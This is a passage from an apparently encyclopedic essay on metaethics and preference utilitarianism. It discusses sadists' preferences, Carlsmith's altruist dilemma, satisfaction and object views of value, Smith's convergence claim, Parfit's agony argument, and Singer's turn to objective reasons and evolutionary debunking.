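| A mother's concern for her son, beyond its effect on her | Counts | Does not count | Does not count |
| A mother's grief when her son dies | Counts | May not count | Counts |
| A sadist's wish, if he never finds out | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count |
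| A sadist's enjoyment, if he watches | Does not count | Does not count | Counts |

Ng objects that Dworkin's rule might exclude a mother's grief, although Dworkin could answer that the mother has also lost opportunities of her own. Under Ng's rule, the preferences of sadists who never find out don't count, because their lives go no better if the prisoner suffers. But if all 1,001 sadists watched, their enjoyment would count, and with enough spectators it could outweigh the prisoner's suffering.

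Any of these exclusions is hard to justify by appealing only to preferences. Harsanyi held that a person's own idealised preferences are the only ultimate test of what is good for that person. He accepted that a hostile preference might survive idealisation, but he excluded it because, he argued, morality rests on goodwill, and goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help him hurt another. This is a plausible view of goodwill, but it does not follow from what the sadist or anyone else wants.

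The exclusion also conflicts with the Pareto condition. Suppose a bully offers a classmate £50 to let him slap her, and she is indifferent between accepting and refusing. The bully prefers the deal and nobody objects, so by the Pareto condition it would be better if it went ahead. But if we ignore his wish to hurt her, he just loses £50 while she is still indifferent, so it would be worse. Harsanyi can keep his theorem only by applying it to edited preferences instead of people's actual ones.

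We might let people decide which preferences to exclude. Most people would probably vote to exclude sadism, but a group of 1,001 sadists and one prisoner would not. Dworkin's rule has the advantage of treating kind and hostile preferences alike, so we can apply it without judging which wishes are wicked. But we would still need to explain why a woman's preferences about her own life should count and her preferences about her son should not, even though those may matter more to her. The natural explanations are that everyone's welfare matters equally or that everyone deserves equal respect, but people might not want to follow either principle.

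Harsanyi could reply that he has assumed goodwill from the start, since he is addressing people who already want to serve humanity. But then their goodwill, rather than the preferences of the people they serve, determines which preferences count.

### An altruist without objective values

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that an altruist who believes nothing is objectively valuable faces a dilemma. If she gives people what she thinks is good for them, she imposes her will on them. If she tries to satisfy everyone's idealised preferences instead, she may end up helping sadists get what they want.

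Suppose the altruist thinks pleasure is what makes a life go well. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Sally wants pleasure for herself, and Bob mostly wants pleasure for Sally too. The altruist can give them five units of pleasure each, or give Sally nine and Bob none. She gives them five each because that total is higher. Both of them are angry, and would still be angry if they were fully informed and had thought it over. If it were an objective fact that pleasure was good for Bob, she could say she had acted on that fact, but otherwise she has only satisfied her own preference. Carlsmith compares her to a Johnny Appleseed who gives apple trees to farmers who would rather have cherry trees, because he likes apple trees.

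If she tries to satisfy everyone's preferences instead, she has to decide who counts as having them. Carlsmith imagines distant machines whose only preference is that there be as many paperclips as possible. If there were enough of them, this view would require her to build paperclip factories instead of saving lives, even though the machines would never find out. She might refuse because the machines have no feelings, but then she needs to explain why feelings matter as well as preferences.

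She might also refuse to serve the sadists. Carlsmith asks how she could justify this, since she adopted the policy to avoid imposing her will on others. Suppose 1,001 paperclip makers each have a preference of strength 0.1 for turning a patch of desert into paperclips, and a conservationist has a preference of strength 100 for leaving it as sand. The numbers are the same as for the sadists and the prisoner, so someone who looks only at preferences has to treat the two cases alike. Most of us think they differ, because in one of them somebody is in agony.

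Carlsmith tentatively answers that altruists should accept that they impose their will to some extent. He would not give people things they don't want, and he would do a lot to help them on their own terms. If a boy wants a games console and his grandmother thinks a guide to wildflowers would be better for him, Carlsmith leans towards the console. He would even help a man whose great wish is for a faraway box to contain an even number of tennis balls, at least if helping were very easy. But he would not make paperclips instead of saving lives, and he wants nothing to do with the sadists' project.

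He thinks this is less domineering in practice than it sounds, because most people welcome help to stay alive, get well and avoid pain. He also thinks we have non-altruistic reasons to respect other people's preferences, since everyone benefits from trade, cooperation and peace. But these reasons, like those Gauthier and Binmore offered, may not protect people who have no power.

On Carlsmith's view, the altruist protects the prisoner because she cares more about his suffering than about giving the sadists what they want. As with Caligula, Carlsmith could oppose someone who cared more about the sadists' wishes, but he could not say that person had overlooked an objective reason to side with the prisoner.

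## Building objective value out of preferences

Many philosophers have hoped to find a firmer basis for helping others than what the helper happens to care about. They start from the fact that people want something and try to show that it is good in a sense that gives even those who do not want it a reason to promote it. If they succeeded, the man's wish for help would make it good for his suitcase to reach the top of the stairs, and Maya would have a reason to carry it whether or not she cared.

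People who call a value "objective" may mean at least three things. They may mean that claims about it are true regardless of anyone's opinion, just as Maya can prefer tea even if all her friends believe she prefers coffee. They may mean that it is the same for everyone, unlike the value of peanuts, which feed one person and could kill another. Or they may mean that it is binding on everyone, so that everyone has a reason to promote it whatever they now want. A value can be objective in some of these senses but not others. For example, the world record for the long jump doesn't depend on opinion and is the same for everyone, but it gives someone who doesn't care about athletics no reason to train.

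### Getting what one wants and the thing one wants

Suppose a woman wants the rainforest to survive for its own sake, and it does. A preference utilitarian will conclude that something good has happened, but in *Value Based on Preferences*, Rabinowicz and Österberg (1996) disagree about what it is. Österberg holds the satisfaction view, that what is good is her getting what she wants. Rabinowicz holds the object view, that what is good is the rainforest's survival, and that her wanting it makes it good.

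They connect these views with two pictures of an ideal utilitarian. A spectator steps back from everybody's wants, including her own, and wishes everyone well. She may not care about rainforests, but she wants the woman to get what she wants. A participant imagines each person's point of view and adopts that person's preferences. She comes to want the rainforest to survive, so she values the rainforest itself.

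Rabinowicz (1996), in *Värde grundat på preferens*, defends the object view with the example of someone who wants to understand the theory of relativity out of pure curiosity. This person cares about understanding the theory, and may not care at all about having one more satisfied preference. Rabinowicz also adapts Butler's point about self-love, arguing that if people wanted only to have their preferences satisfied, they would have no preferences to satisfy. The satisfaction view therefore depends on people caring about things like physics and rainforests, yet it implies that these things have no value. If everything people want is worthless, it is hard to see why getting it would be good for them.

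The participant model has difficulties too. The philosopher Ingmar Persson asked whether someone who takes over a man's wish for a job would then want the job himself and become a rival. Brännmark (1998), in *Deltagarmodellen för preferensutilitarism*, replies that the man wants a state of affairs in which he, and nobody else, gets the job, so anyone who truly shares his preference wants that too. But Brännmark also points out that a person's preferences usually support one another. Hardly anyone loves Haydn's Paris symphonies but has no interest in other music. If a machine implanted such a preference, it would probably fade at once because nothing supported it, and a preference taken over from a stranger might fade for the same reason.

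It is also unclear whether a spectator would accept the satisfaction view. McNaughton and Garrard ask why someone so detached that she cares nothing for what people want should still care that they get it. They think the view rests more simply on the beliefs that what matters is how well people's lives go and that lives go well when people get what they want. Van Roojen (1996) suggests that people who hold the object view do so for a different reason, which is that they think people are the best judges of what is valuable. If so, the satisfaction view is about welfare and the object view is about whose judgement to trust, so they are not rival versions of one idea.

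### Tennis balls, dead people and pills

In Carlsmith's example, a man we can call Hugo wants a faraway box to contain an even number of tennis balls. If it contains 11, both views favour adding one. On the satisfaction view, this is good because Hugo gets what he wants, though he will never know. On the object view, it is good that the box contains an even number.

The object view has a stranger implication. Rabinowicz holds that people's actual preferences determine what is valuable in every possible situation, even those where they would have wanted something else. He borrows a comparison from Krister Bykvist. If people had chosen a longer standard metre, they would have said that a metre-long umbrella was shorter than a metre, but the umbrella would have been just as long as it is now. Similarly, if we want the rainforest to survive even in a world where nobody would care about it, its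 survival would be good in that world. This sounds right for the rainforest, but if Hugo's preference is equally unconditional, an even number of balls would be good even in a world where he had never been born.

Rabinowicz could answer that a participant who takes over Hugo's preference will see in even numbers whatever Hugo sees in them. But if she tries this and sees nothing in them, she must either accept a value she cannot see or leave Hugo's preference out. To leave it out, she needs a standard other than the fact that somebody has the preference.

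The wishes of the dead are a problem for both views. In *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, Rønnow-Rasmussen argues that a preference is satisfied if what the person wanted happens, even if the person has died or stopped wanting it. Suppose a woman's dying wish, with a strength of 10, was that her family never sell the house. Her great-grandchildren, who never met her, want to sell it, with a total strength of 6. If only strength counts, they should keep the house.

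Rønnow-Rasmussen also imagines choosing which of two worlds should continue. In one, living beings get the pleasures they want. In the other, everybody has died, but the world contains what they wanted it to contain. If the preferences of the dead were strong enough, we should choose the second world. We could avoid this conclusion by counting only the pleasure people feel when they learn that they have got what they wanted. But a father may want his daughters to be happy whether or not he ever hears about it, and his wish would then count only to the extent that it led to pleasure for him.

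The satisfaction view faces a further problem. Zinke points out in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* that we can satisfy people by changing either the world or their preferences. Suppose it would cost £500 to deliver another ball to Hugo's box, while a £1 pill would make him want an odd number instead. The table shows what each view implies, assuming that Hugo actually wants an even number and wants it unconditionally.

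| What Hugo wants | Balls in the box | Satisfaction view | Object view |
|---|---|---|---|
| An even number | 12 | Good | Good |
| An odd number, because of the pill | 11 | Good | Bad |
| Neither | 12 | Neither good nor bad | Good |

Zinke thinks it is sometimes right to change what people want. If a teenager longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice, her parents might do well to interest her in painting. But Zinke also imagines a preference adjustment machine, which deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and makes her want, as strongly as possible, whatever is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, she will want it to be even. If preference satisfaction is all that matters, we ought to connect everybody to the machine.

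Most people would object that they want to keep the preferences they have, but that is another preference, and the machine could change it first. Zinke considers the rule that we should satisfy people's existing preferences where we can, and change them only where we cannot. The rule gives sensible answers, but the obvious reason for it is that people should shape their own preferences, which is a claim about autonomy rather than about how many preferences are satisfied. Christoph Fehige has proposed that frustrated preferences are bad but satisfied ones are only neutral. On his view, we gain nothing by making people want things they already have, but we would still have a reason to delete the preferences we cannot satisfy.

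The object view seems to deal with the machine better. If people now think it is bad to be lonely, making lonely people enjoy being lonely does not make loneliness good. But this verdict relies on the preferences people have before anyone switches the machine on. Afterwards, everybody would want the world to be exactly as it is, and by those preferences the machine did no harm. Rabinowicz accepts that value is relative to whichever preferences people actually have.

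Counting only idealised preferences might help, but van Roojen argues that the object view then faces a dilemma. If all actual and possible people would have the same idealised preferences, there is no need to give special weight to those of actual people. If their idealised preferences would differ, we have no grounds for thinking that actual people are right and merely possible people are wrong, so we should admit that value is relative.

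### What people would want if they knew more

Philosophers idealise preferences to avoid counting something as good for a person when she wants it only because of a mistake. As Voorhoeve explains, Arneson hoped to do this while staying as close as possible to the person's own view of her life. Others have used similar ideas to explain what it is for anything to be good.

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly pictures all the relevant facts without pressure from anyone else. A man who has hated dogs since one bit him in childhood might lose his aversion if he kept picturing how most dogs behave. Brandt proposed using "good" to mean what it is rational to desire in this sense.

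This test can give the wrong result, because someone who knows everything has different needs from someone who doesn't. A fully informed tourist would not want a map. In two papers from 1986, Peter Railton therefore asked what a fully informed version of a person would want his actual, uninformed self to seek. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids, so that is what would be good for him.

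David Lewis, in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), distinguished desiring something from valuing it. An addict may desire a drug but wish he didn't. Lewis thought that to value something is to desire to desire it. In his view, something is good if we would value it under the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance, meaning after we had imagined as vividly and completely as we could what it would be like. By "we", he meant the speaker and people sufficiently like him.

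Lewis saw that this makes value depend on what we are like. If we had been disposed to value seasickness and petty sleaze, they would have been good. We could avoid this by stipulating, as Rabinowicz does, that our actual dispositions settle what is good in every possible situation. Lewis thought this trick makes the worry harder to express but doesn't remove it.

Murphy (1999) describes two objections to accounts that rely on full information. David Sobel argued that we can value things as we do partly because of our limitations. For example, someone who always knew the score in advance might have no interest in football, but we would learn little from her indifference about what football is worth to an ordinary fan. Connie Rosati argued that a fully informed person would be so different from us that her wishes would have no authority over us. Railton's version partly avoids the first objection,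 since the better-informed person considers what she wants for the fan rather than for herself. But the fan can still ask why he should take her advice if she shares so little of his outlook.

None of these accounts guarantees that people would end up wanting the same things. Information can correct the desires of an addict or a thirsty traveller because they already want to be well, but it would not change those of the ideally coherent Caligula, who already knows what he is doing.

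### Smith's convergence claim

The Australian philosopher Michael Smith made agreement part of the definition of value in *The Moral Problem* (1994). Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, looks back at the book's argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. A person has a reason to bring something about if and only if it is desirable and she is able to do so.
2. Something is desirable in a situation if and only if fully rational people would want it for that situation, and their wanting it would not be arbitrary.
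3. If only some fully rational people would want it, the difference between them comes from what they happened to want to begin with, which is arbitrary. If all of them would want it, their desire is not arbitrary.
4. So something is desirable in a situation if and only if all fully rational people would want it for that situation.
5. All fully rational people would want certain things, such as that people flourish or that everyone receives equal concern and respect.
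6. So everyone has a reason to promote these things, including those who do not want them now.

Smith's fully rational people have no false beliefs and know every relevant fact. They deliberate as Williams described and are not depressed or apathetic. Their desires are also as coherent and unified as possible, and making them so can give rise to new ones. Suppose Maya wants to help her brother when he is hurt, her friend when she is ill and her neighbour when he is locked out. A general desire to help people in difficulty would unify these three desires and extend to the man at the station.

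But a desire to help people she knows would unify them just as well and would not extend to him. We could rule this out by building concern for strangers into the definition of rationality, but Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, notes that this would make agreement trivial. Sobel argues that Smith has not adequately justified the claims that reasons require convergence and that we can expect it.

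Tastes are the obvious counterexamples, since nobody expects all rational people to prefer beer to wine. Smith replied that a person's tastes are part of her situation. A beer drinker and a wine drinker can agree that whoever prefers wine has a reason to visit a good wine bar. Sobel considers this a strength of Smith's theory, but he uses Gibbard's distinction between tastes and ideals to show how much agreement Smith still needs. Gibbard's dislike of spinach was a taste, because he was willing to eat it if he came to like it. He opposed being cruel even in a situation where he would want to be, which made his opposition to cruelty an ideal.

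Smith's rational people would therefore have to agree about which of their preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and then agree about the ideals, personal as well as moral. For example, one person wants to dress fashionably even if she stops caring about fashion, while another thinks that clothes matter only to people who like them. Neither has to be wrong about any fact, and it is hard to see which of them has incoherent desires.

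Sobel also rejects Smith's grounds for step 3. Smith thought a consideration loses its authority if it is arbitrary. But someone could be perfectly rational without preferring chocolate ice cream to vanilla, and her preference still gives her a reason to choose chocolate. Sobel sees nothing confused in the idea that all reasons are like this. Smith also argued that if reasons differed from person to person, people who argued about them would be talking about different things. Sobel answers that two people can argue about what reasons Maya has. On a desire-based theory, they are arguing about what she would want after deliberating well, and one of them may be mistaken.

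Smith was optimistic about step 5 mainly because he thought moral argument tends to produce agreement. People once disagreed about slavery, for example, and now hardly anyone defends it. This is some evidence that reflection leads people to agree, but these people shared a human nature and usually much of a culture. It is little evidence that people who start from very different desires would agree, and Smith's definition requires everyone to agree.

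The philosopher Gilbert Harman described a successful criminal who has no concern for his victims and no apparent reason to acquire any. Smith replied that such a man is intellectually arrogant, because he sticks to his opinion about what he has reason to do although almost everyone disagrees. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* argues that this reply is inadequate, because a criminal could take the disagreement seriously, recheck his reasoning with an open mind, and still not care. If he made no mistake, there would be no convergence on concern for other people. By Smith's definition, the rest of us would then have no reason to help anyone either, however much we cared about them.

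Smith now thinks that the argument in his book leads to "a dead end". He grants that people can want very different things without apparently lacking coherence or unity, which is why he had added the requirement of convergence. But requiring convergence does not show that people's desires would converge. He now starts from what it is to be an agent, a being that can find out what the world is like and satisfy its desires in it. *The Ethics of Agency* (Smith 2025) defends two moral principles that we must weigh against each other, one similar to a rule about how to treat people and the other similar to a principle of promoting good consequences. If this argument works, it will rest on something all agents share, rather than on their different desires converging on reflection.

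### Which kind of objectivity each account achieves

All these accounts make value independent of opinion. Lonnie would still be wrong about milk if everybody agreed with him. The accounts differ on whether value is objective in the other two senses.

| Account | Same for everyone? | Binding on everyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Österberg's satisfaction view | Yes | Only if everyone has a reason to promote what is good |
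| Rabinowicz's object view | Yes, relative to actual preferences | Only if everyone has a reason to promote what is good |
| Brandt and Railton on a person's good | No | No |
| Railton on moral rightness | Yes | No |
| Lewis | Only among people who are sufficiently alike | Only on people who are sufficiently alike |
| Smith's 1994 account | Yes, if all fully rational people would agree | Yes, if all fully rational people would agree |

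On Railton's account, an act is morally right if fully informed people would approve of it when they counted everybody's interests equally. This standard is the same for everyone, and Maya can work out that carrying the suitcase meets it, just as she can work out that a jump has broken a record. But Railton accepted that people who do not care about such a standard may have no reason to follow it.

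The satisfaction view implies that it would be good for the man to get his suitcase upstairs, whatever Maya wants. This may seem to be an improvement, but the view's basic principle does not come from anyone's preferences. Van Weelden (2018), in *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value*, makes this point about welfare. A woman may long to meet the actor William Shatner but not care about the combined fact that she wants to meet him and does. On the satisfaction view, that fact is good for her anyway, so Van Weelden classes the view with objective theories of welfare. Similarly, the man at the station wants his suitcase upstairs, but perhaps nobody there cares whether preferences in general are satisfied. If satisfying his preference still gives Maya a reason to help, that reason does not depend on what she wants.

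## Reasons that do not depend on preferences

Derek Parfit believed that people have some reasons to act that do not depend on what they want. His main argument concerns a person's own future pain. Sobel (2011) explains in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism* that this is a stronger starting point than morality. Many people who hold a desire-based theory of reasons can accept that someone like the ideally coherent Caligula has no reason to be moral, but it is much harder to accept that someone about to be in agony might have no reason to prevent it.

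### The agony argument

Suppose Tess knows that she will spend next Friday in agony unless she sees a dentist this week. She has pictured accurately what it will be like, and she still doesn't care. Parfit thought that someone like Tess had a reason to call the dentist anyway. His argument, from *On What Matters* (2011), goes roughly like this:

1. Everyone has a reason now to avoid future agony.
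2. On a desire-based theory, Tess has a reason to do something now only if it would serve what she wants now, or what she would want now after informed deliberation.
3. Tess could deliberate well, with all the facts, and still have no desire now to avoid Friday's agony.
4. So on a desire-based theory, Tess might have no reason to avoid it.
5. So desire-based theories are false.

Someone might reject premise 3 by arguing that a state is agony only if the person in it wants it to stop. Parfit agreed that on Friday Tess will want the agony to stop, but premise 3 is about what she wants today.

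Premise 1 is hard to deny if, as Chappell suggests in *Parfit's Ethics*, "agony" means a state that a person experiences as wholly bad. Someone who puts up with pain because it brings her pleasure still has a reason to avoid the pain, though her reason to seek the pleasure may be stronger. But the premise also rules out nihilism, the view that nobody has a reason to do anything. *Subjective Prohibitions* (2010) therefore recommends a more modest argument, which objects only to the reasons that desire-based theories say people do have. Even someone who doubts that reasons exist can deny that wanting to torture a puppy gives a person a reason to do it.

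Parfit's account of why agony is bad gives people's attitudes a larger role than we might expect. He thought that it is bad to have a sensation while intensely disliking it, but that no sensation is bad in itself and nobody has a reason to like or dislike any particular sensation. He denied that disliking is a kind of desire, because we can dislike only the sensations we are having now, and because dislikes, unlike desires, cannot be fulfilled. Sobel answers that there are many kinds of desire, so these differences show at most that dislikes are unlike some of them. If dislikes are desires, a desire-based theorist can trust them more than any others, because the people who have them are fully informed about what the sensation is like. On this view, Tess will have a desire-based reason to stop the pain once it starts, which leaves the question of whether she has one today.

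### Indifference to future Tuesdays

Parfit also imagined a man who would choose a painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one on Wednesday. The man knows that he will regret his choice, but he does not care about anything he will feel on a future Tuesday. Parfit thought the man was irrational, because he prefers the worse of two pains for no reason.

Sharon Street, who accepts that a coherent Caligula would have reason to torture people, defended this man in a 2009 paper. According to a reply, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), she considers two versions of the story. In one, the man's attitude changes at midnight, and on Tuesday he hates the pain and tries to escape the operation he arranged on Monday. It is almost as if another person takes over his body once a week, so we may think he is wronging somebody rather than being irrational.

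In the other version, the man, whom Street calls Indy, does not mind the pain even on Tuesday. Every Tuesday he becomes as detached from pain as a Buddhist monk who stays calm on hot coals. He does not suffer in the ordinary way, so it seems sensible for him to have his operations then.

The reply is that Indy's preference is not really about Tuesdays. If someone locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding pain. To test whether he is indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays as such, we could offer him a choice between two sessions in a machine. One would give him intense suffering on Tuesday while making him believe it was Wednesday, so his usual detachment would not protect him. The other would give him moderate suffering on Wednesday. If he chooses Wednesday, he wants to avoid suffering like everyone else, but if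 he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit said.

Street could still insist that a man who chose Tuesday would be making no mistake, since the choice fits everything he cares about. That is consistent with what she says about Caligula. But unlike Caligula, who gets something he wants from his victims' pain, this man gets nothing from his own.

Michael Smith tried to explain what is wrong with the man without appealing to objective reasons. He thought that the man's desires are less coherent because they draw an arbitrary line between Tuesdays and other days. Parfit answered that the line is arbitrary only because the day of the week, unlike the mildness of a pain, gives us no reason to care less about it. Anyone who calls the line arbitrary for this reason already believes that certain facts give people reasons to care, whatever they want. Chappell adds that the man could make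 his desires consistent by ceasing to care about agony on any day, but this would make his mistake worse.

### Two ways to derive the reason from desires

Sobel accepts that Tess has a reason to call the dentist today and argues that a desire-based theory can explain it. He proposes the Reasons Transfer Principle, under which a person who will later have a reason to get something has a reason now to help bring it about. On Friday, Tess will want the pain to stop and so will have a reason to stop it. She therefore has a reason to call the dentist today.

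Parfit claimed that desire-based theories cannot use future desires in this way. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer agree in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014). According to Schultz's review, they think the principle brings in an objective requirement of prudence. Sobel replies that the principle does not tell Tess what is worth wanting, and gives her no guidance unless she will want something. Desire-based theories already include requirements that apply whatever people want, such as the requirement that preferences be transitive. If Parfit still refuses to call the resulting view subjectivist, Sobel advises its supporters to "get over the loss of the label" and accept it anyway.

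Chappell objects that Sobel's principle treats all future desires alike. If Tess were going to want to count blades of grass as strongly as she will want the pain to stop, the principle implies that she would have an equally strong reason to prepare for that. The same would be true if she were going to want to be in agony, even though she would not enjoy it. The principle gives the right answer about the dentist, but only because Tess will want the pain to stop. It does not consider whether that desire is more sensible than a desire to count grass.

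Even if Sobel is right, Maya has no reason to carry the suitcase. His principle transfers reasons from one time in a person's life to another, and the man who needs help is a different person. Sobel thinks there is a principled difference between the two cases, because looking after one's future self serves one's own concerns, whatever they turn out to be, while helping people in distress may not.

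In *Parfit's Mistaken Metaethics*, Smith offers an argument that would also cover other people's welfare. On his account, a rational being has the capacity to form beliefs for good reasons and the capacity to get what she wants. These can conflict, as when a woman who badly wants to be healthy persuades herself that a lump is harmless. Smith argues that the two capacities are compatible only in someone who strongly desires not to interfere with either one in anyone, herself included, and to help everyone keep both. Agony undermines both capacities, so anyone fully rational would want to prevent it. Smith still defines what is desirable as what fully rational people would want, so everyone has a reason to avoid agony, including people who do not care about it now.

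Smith admits this is only a sketch. The step from oneself to others needs the most support, because a person could apparently form her beliefs honestly and get what she wants without caring whether anyone else can do the same. The argument also seems wrong about why agony matters. A pain that left Tess able to think clearly and go about her business would not count as agony in Smith's sense, however much she hated it.

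### Whose agony gives a person reasons

Even if the replies fail and Tess has an objective reason to avoid her own agony, she might still have no reason to prevent anyone else's. Henry Sidgwick saw this problem in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). As Schultz explains, Sidgwick thought that careful reflection reveals self-evident principles. One, prudence, is that we should not prefer a smaller good now to a larger one later. Another, benevolence, is that other people's good is just as important as our own.

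The principle of prudence compares only earlier and later goods, so it does not itself favour the person who follows it. But Sidgwick also found it reasonable for a person to aim above all at her own good. He could not show that this was less rational than aiming at everyone's good, and he called the conflict the dualism of practical reason. Suppose Maya could spare a stranger ten hours of agony by enduring one hour herself. She should refuse according to rational egoism but accept according to universal benevolence. If there were an afterlife in which people got what they deserved, she would lose nothing by accepting. Sidgwick spent years on psychical research, partly in the hope of finding evidence for a more rational kind of religion.

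A rational egoist can agree with Parfit that a person's own agony gives her a reason whether or not she cares about it, but denies that other people's agony does. The table shows what each view implies about someone who cares about neither her own agony nor other people's, assuming that nothing else she wants is at stake.

| View | Reason to prevent her own future agony? | Reason to prevent a stranger's agony? |
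|---|---|---|
| Desire-based theory, present desires only | No | No |
| Desire-based theory with Sobel's principle | Yes | No |
| Rational egoism | Yes | No |
| Universal benevolence | Yes | Yes |

Parfit argued against rational egoism in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one example, he chooses a painful death to save several other people, although he would have a good life without remorse if he let them die. He knows the facts, thinks clearly and is doing what he most wants. A rational egoist has to call this choice irrational. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*, finds this kind of objection convincing, and much more persuasive than Parfit's elaborate arguments. But the example shows only that it can be rational to put others first. It does not show that someone who prefers to let them die is any less rational.

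Parfit tried to close this gap by comparing different times with different people. Egoists think it is irrational to prefer a small benefit to a much larger one merely because the small one comes sooner. They might defend this by saying that a pain feels just as bad whenever it happens. But it also feels just as bad whoever has it, so the same defence would make it irrational to prefer a small benefit to a much larger one for someone else merely because the small one is one's own. Parfit concluded that egoists should either let people ignore their own future or require them to care about others.

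An egoist can reply, as Maya could to Nagel, that her future pains will be hers and a stranger's will not. Parfit thought this difference mattered less than people suppose, because he doubted that any deep fact makes someone the same person over time.

### Singer's change of mind

Peter Singer defended preference utilitarianism for most of his career, and in his early work he relied on Hare's argument from the meaning of "ought". He also accepted the view, associated with David Hume, that we can use reason to work out how to get what we want but not what to want.

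*Singer's shift* (Camosy, 2012) describes how this changed. In the 2011 edition of *Practical Ethics*, Singer wrote that he was more willing to consider the idea that there are objective ethical truths, but did not yet accept it. At a conference in Oxford that May, he said he no longer held Hume's view of practical reason.

Parfit seems to have been the main influence. In a June 2011 column for the Taipei Times, Singer singled out Parfit's claim that we can see that a person has a reason to avoid future agony, whatever she now wants, much as we can see that one plus one equals two. He added that Parfit thought we can also have reasons to prevent other people's agony, although these may not be conclusive. Singer was also impressed by Parfit's answer to the objection that philosophers disagree about morality, which was that the best versions of three rival moral theories lead to the same principles.

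Singer moved further from his earlier position in *The Point of View of the Universe*, which he wrote with de Lazari-Radek. They used the man who is indifferent to Tuesdays to argue that people's basic desires are open to rational criticism. They also argued that judging an act to be right can produce a desire to do it. If so, Williams was wrong to think that a person can reach a new motive only by deliberating from old ones.

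They also abandoned the idea that getting what we want is what makes our lives go well. After raising objections to every form of that theory, they concluded that Sidgwick's hedonism was the most plausible alternative. On this view, only desirable states of consciousness, or pleasure, are good in themselves for a conscious being.

The change about reasons did not require the change about welfare, because someone could believe that everyone has an objective reason to satisfy other people's preferences. But together the two changes deal with some of the cases that trouble preference utilitarians. Like Ng's rule, hedonism gives no weight to the wishes of sadists who never find out what happens to their victim, although it still counts the pleasure of sadists who watch.

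The resulting theory also requires much more than helping someone with a suitcase. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think people in rich countries have objective reasons to make great sacrifices to relieve extreme poverty.

### Whether evolution discredits egoism

Singer still had to deal with Sidgwick's conflict. De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, argue that we can resolve it in favour of impartiality. They take their method from Street, who had used evolution to argue against the whole idea of objective value. She argued that natural selection shaped our beliefs about what matters by favouring attitudes that helped our ancestors to survive and have children, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if those attitudes matched objective truths about value. Darwin had similarly suggested that if we had evolved to live as bees do, mothers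 would think it their duty to kill their fertile daughters.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept much of this but think that one principle escapes. On the accounts that Schultz and Hauskeller (2015), in *Lazari-Radek and Singer on the Objectivity of Ethics*, give, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An intuition is most reliable when it seems self-evident after careful reflection, other careful thinkers independently agree, and we cannot plausibly explain it by a process that has nothing to do with its truth.
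2. Evolution plausibly explains why people believe they should put themselves and their relatives first. Those who did so left more descendants.
3. Evolution does not directly explain the belief that everyone's good matters equally, because acting on it would tend to leave a person with fewer descendants.
4. We can explain the belief in equal concern as a product of reason. The ability to reason helped our ancestors to survive, and it came as a package that also lets us do advanced mathematics and grasp moral truths.
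5. So universal benevolence meets all the conditions for reliability and rational egoism does not.

If the argument succeeds, the man's need gives Maya a reason, and her feeling that only her own concerns could give her one is a leftover from natural selection. But de Lazari-Radek and Singer acknowledge that the argument depends on how reason evolved. Deductive and mathematical reasoning take place in different parts of the brain and may have evolved separately, so moral reasoning may have evolved separately too. They say their argument fails if reason did not evolve as a package.

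Hauskeller thinks that the package would not help them anyway. If belief in universal benevolence is a by-product of a useful ability, that explains why people hold it without assuming that it is true. People may have arrived at a belief by an unreliable route even if it did not spread by helping them to reproduce.

It is also unclear whether evolution explains rational egoism. Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, points out that natural selection might well lead people to give priority to themselves and their children. But egoists hold the much stranger belief that a person has reason to promote *only* her own good. A thorough egoist would probably have done badly in the small groups where our ancestors lived, so evolution may even explain why most people reject egoism.

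### Kahane's dilemma

Kahane grants the evolutionary claims in his main objection. Universal benevolence requires Maya to give everyone's good equal weight, but does not specify what is good for anyone. To apply the principle to the suitcase, she also has to believe something like "pain is bad". Evolution explains that belief better than it explains almost any other. Street had pointed out that creatures who enjoyed breaking their bones would have left few descendants.

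So if an evolutionary explanation discredits belief in egoism, it also discredits the belief that suffering is bad. Benevolence might survive, but only as an empty instruction to share out equally something we could not identify. Evolution seems least able to explain views of the good life such as celibate communion with God or the ascetic contemplation of philosophy. A utilitarian who kept only those views would have no reason to care about anyone's pain.

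De Lazari-Radek and Singer could try to defend in several ways the belief that suffering is bad. Kahane argues that each defence would also protect the beliefs they want to discredit.

| Defence of the belief that suffering is bad | Why it also protects concern for oneself |
|---|---|
| Evolution did not produce the belief. | Putting oneself first helps a creature survive only if it also avoids things like pain, so evolution must have produced both attitudes together. |
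| Reason independently confirms the belief. | Sidgwick thought that reason also confirmed egoism. |
| We may rely on our deepest convictions when we test our beliefs. | Many people are deeply convinced that they may favour themselves and their families. |
| Value is not objective, so evolution is no threat to the belief. | Evolution is then no threat to self-concern either. |

One defence is harder for egoists to copy. Someone might claim that we know pain is bad simply by feeling it, whereas nobody can feel that her own good has priority. Kahane replies that feeling pain tells us what pain is like, but not obviously that there is an objective reason to avoid it, and that evolution can explain why we believe there is such a reason whenever we are in pain. Even if the defence works, it is of limited use to a utilitarian. Maya feels only her own pain, so at best she learns that her own pain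 is bad, which an egoist already accepts.

An evolutionary explanation can only take away a person's justification for a belief, so none of this shows that universal benevolence is false or that suffering is not bad. But Kahane's dilemma seems to show that evolution cannot settle Sidgwick's conflict. If we must give up either benevolence or the belief that suffering is bad, Kahane expects most people to keep the belief about suffering.

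### Crisp on egoism and the self

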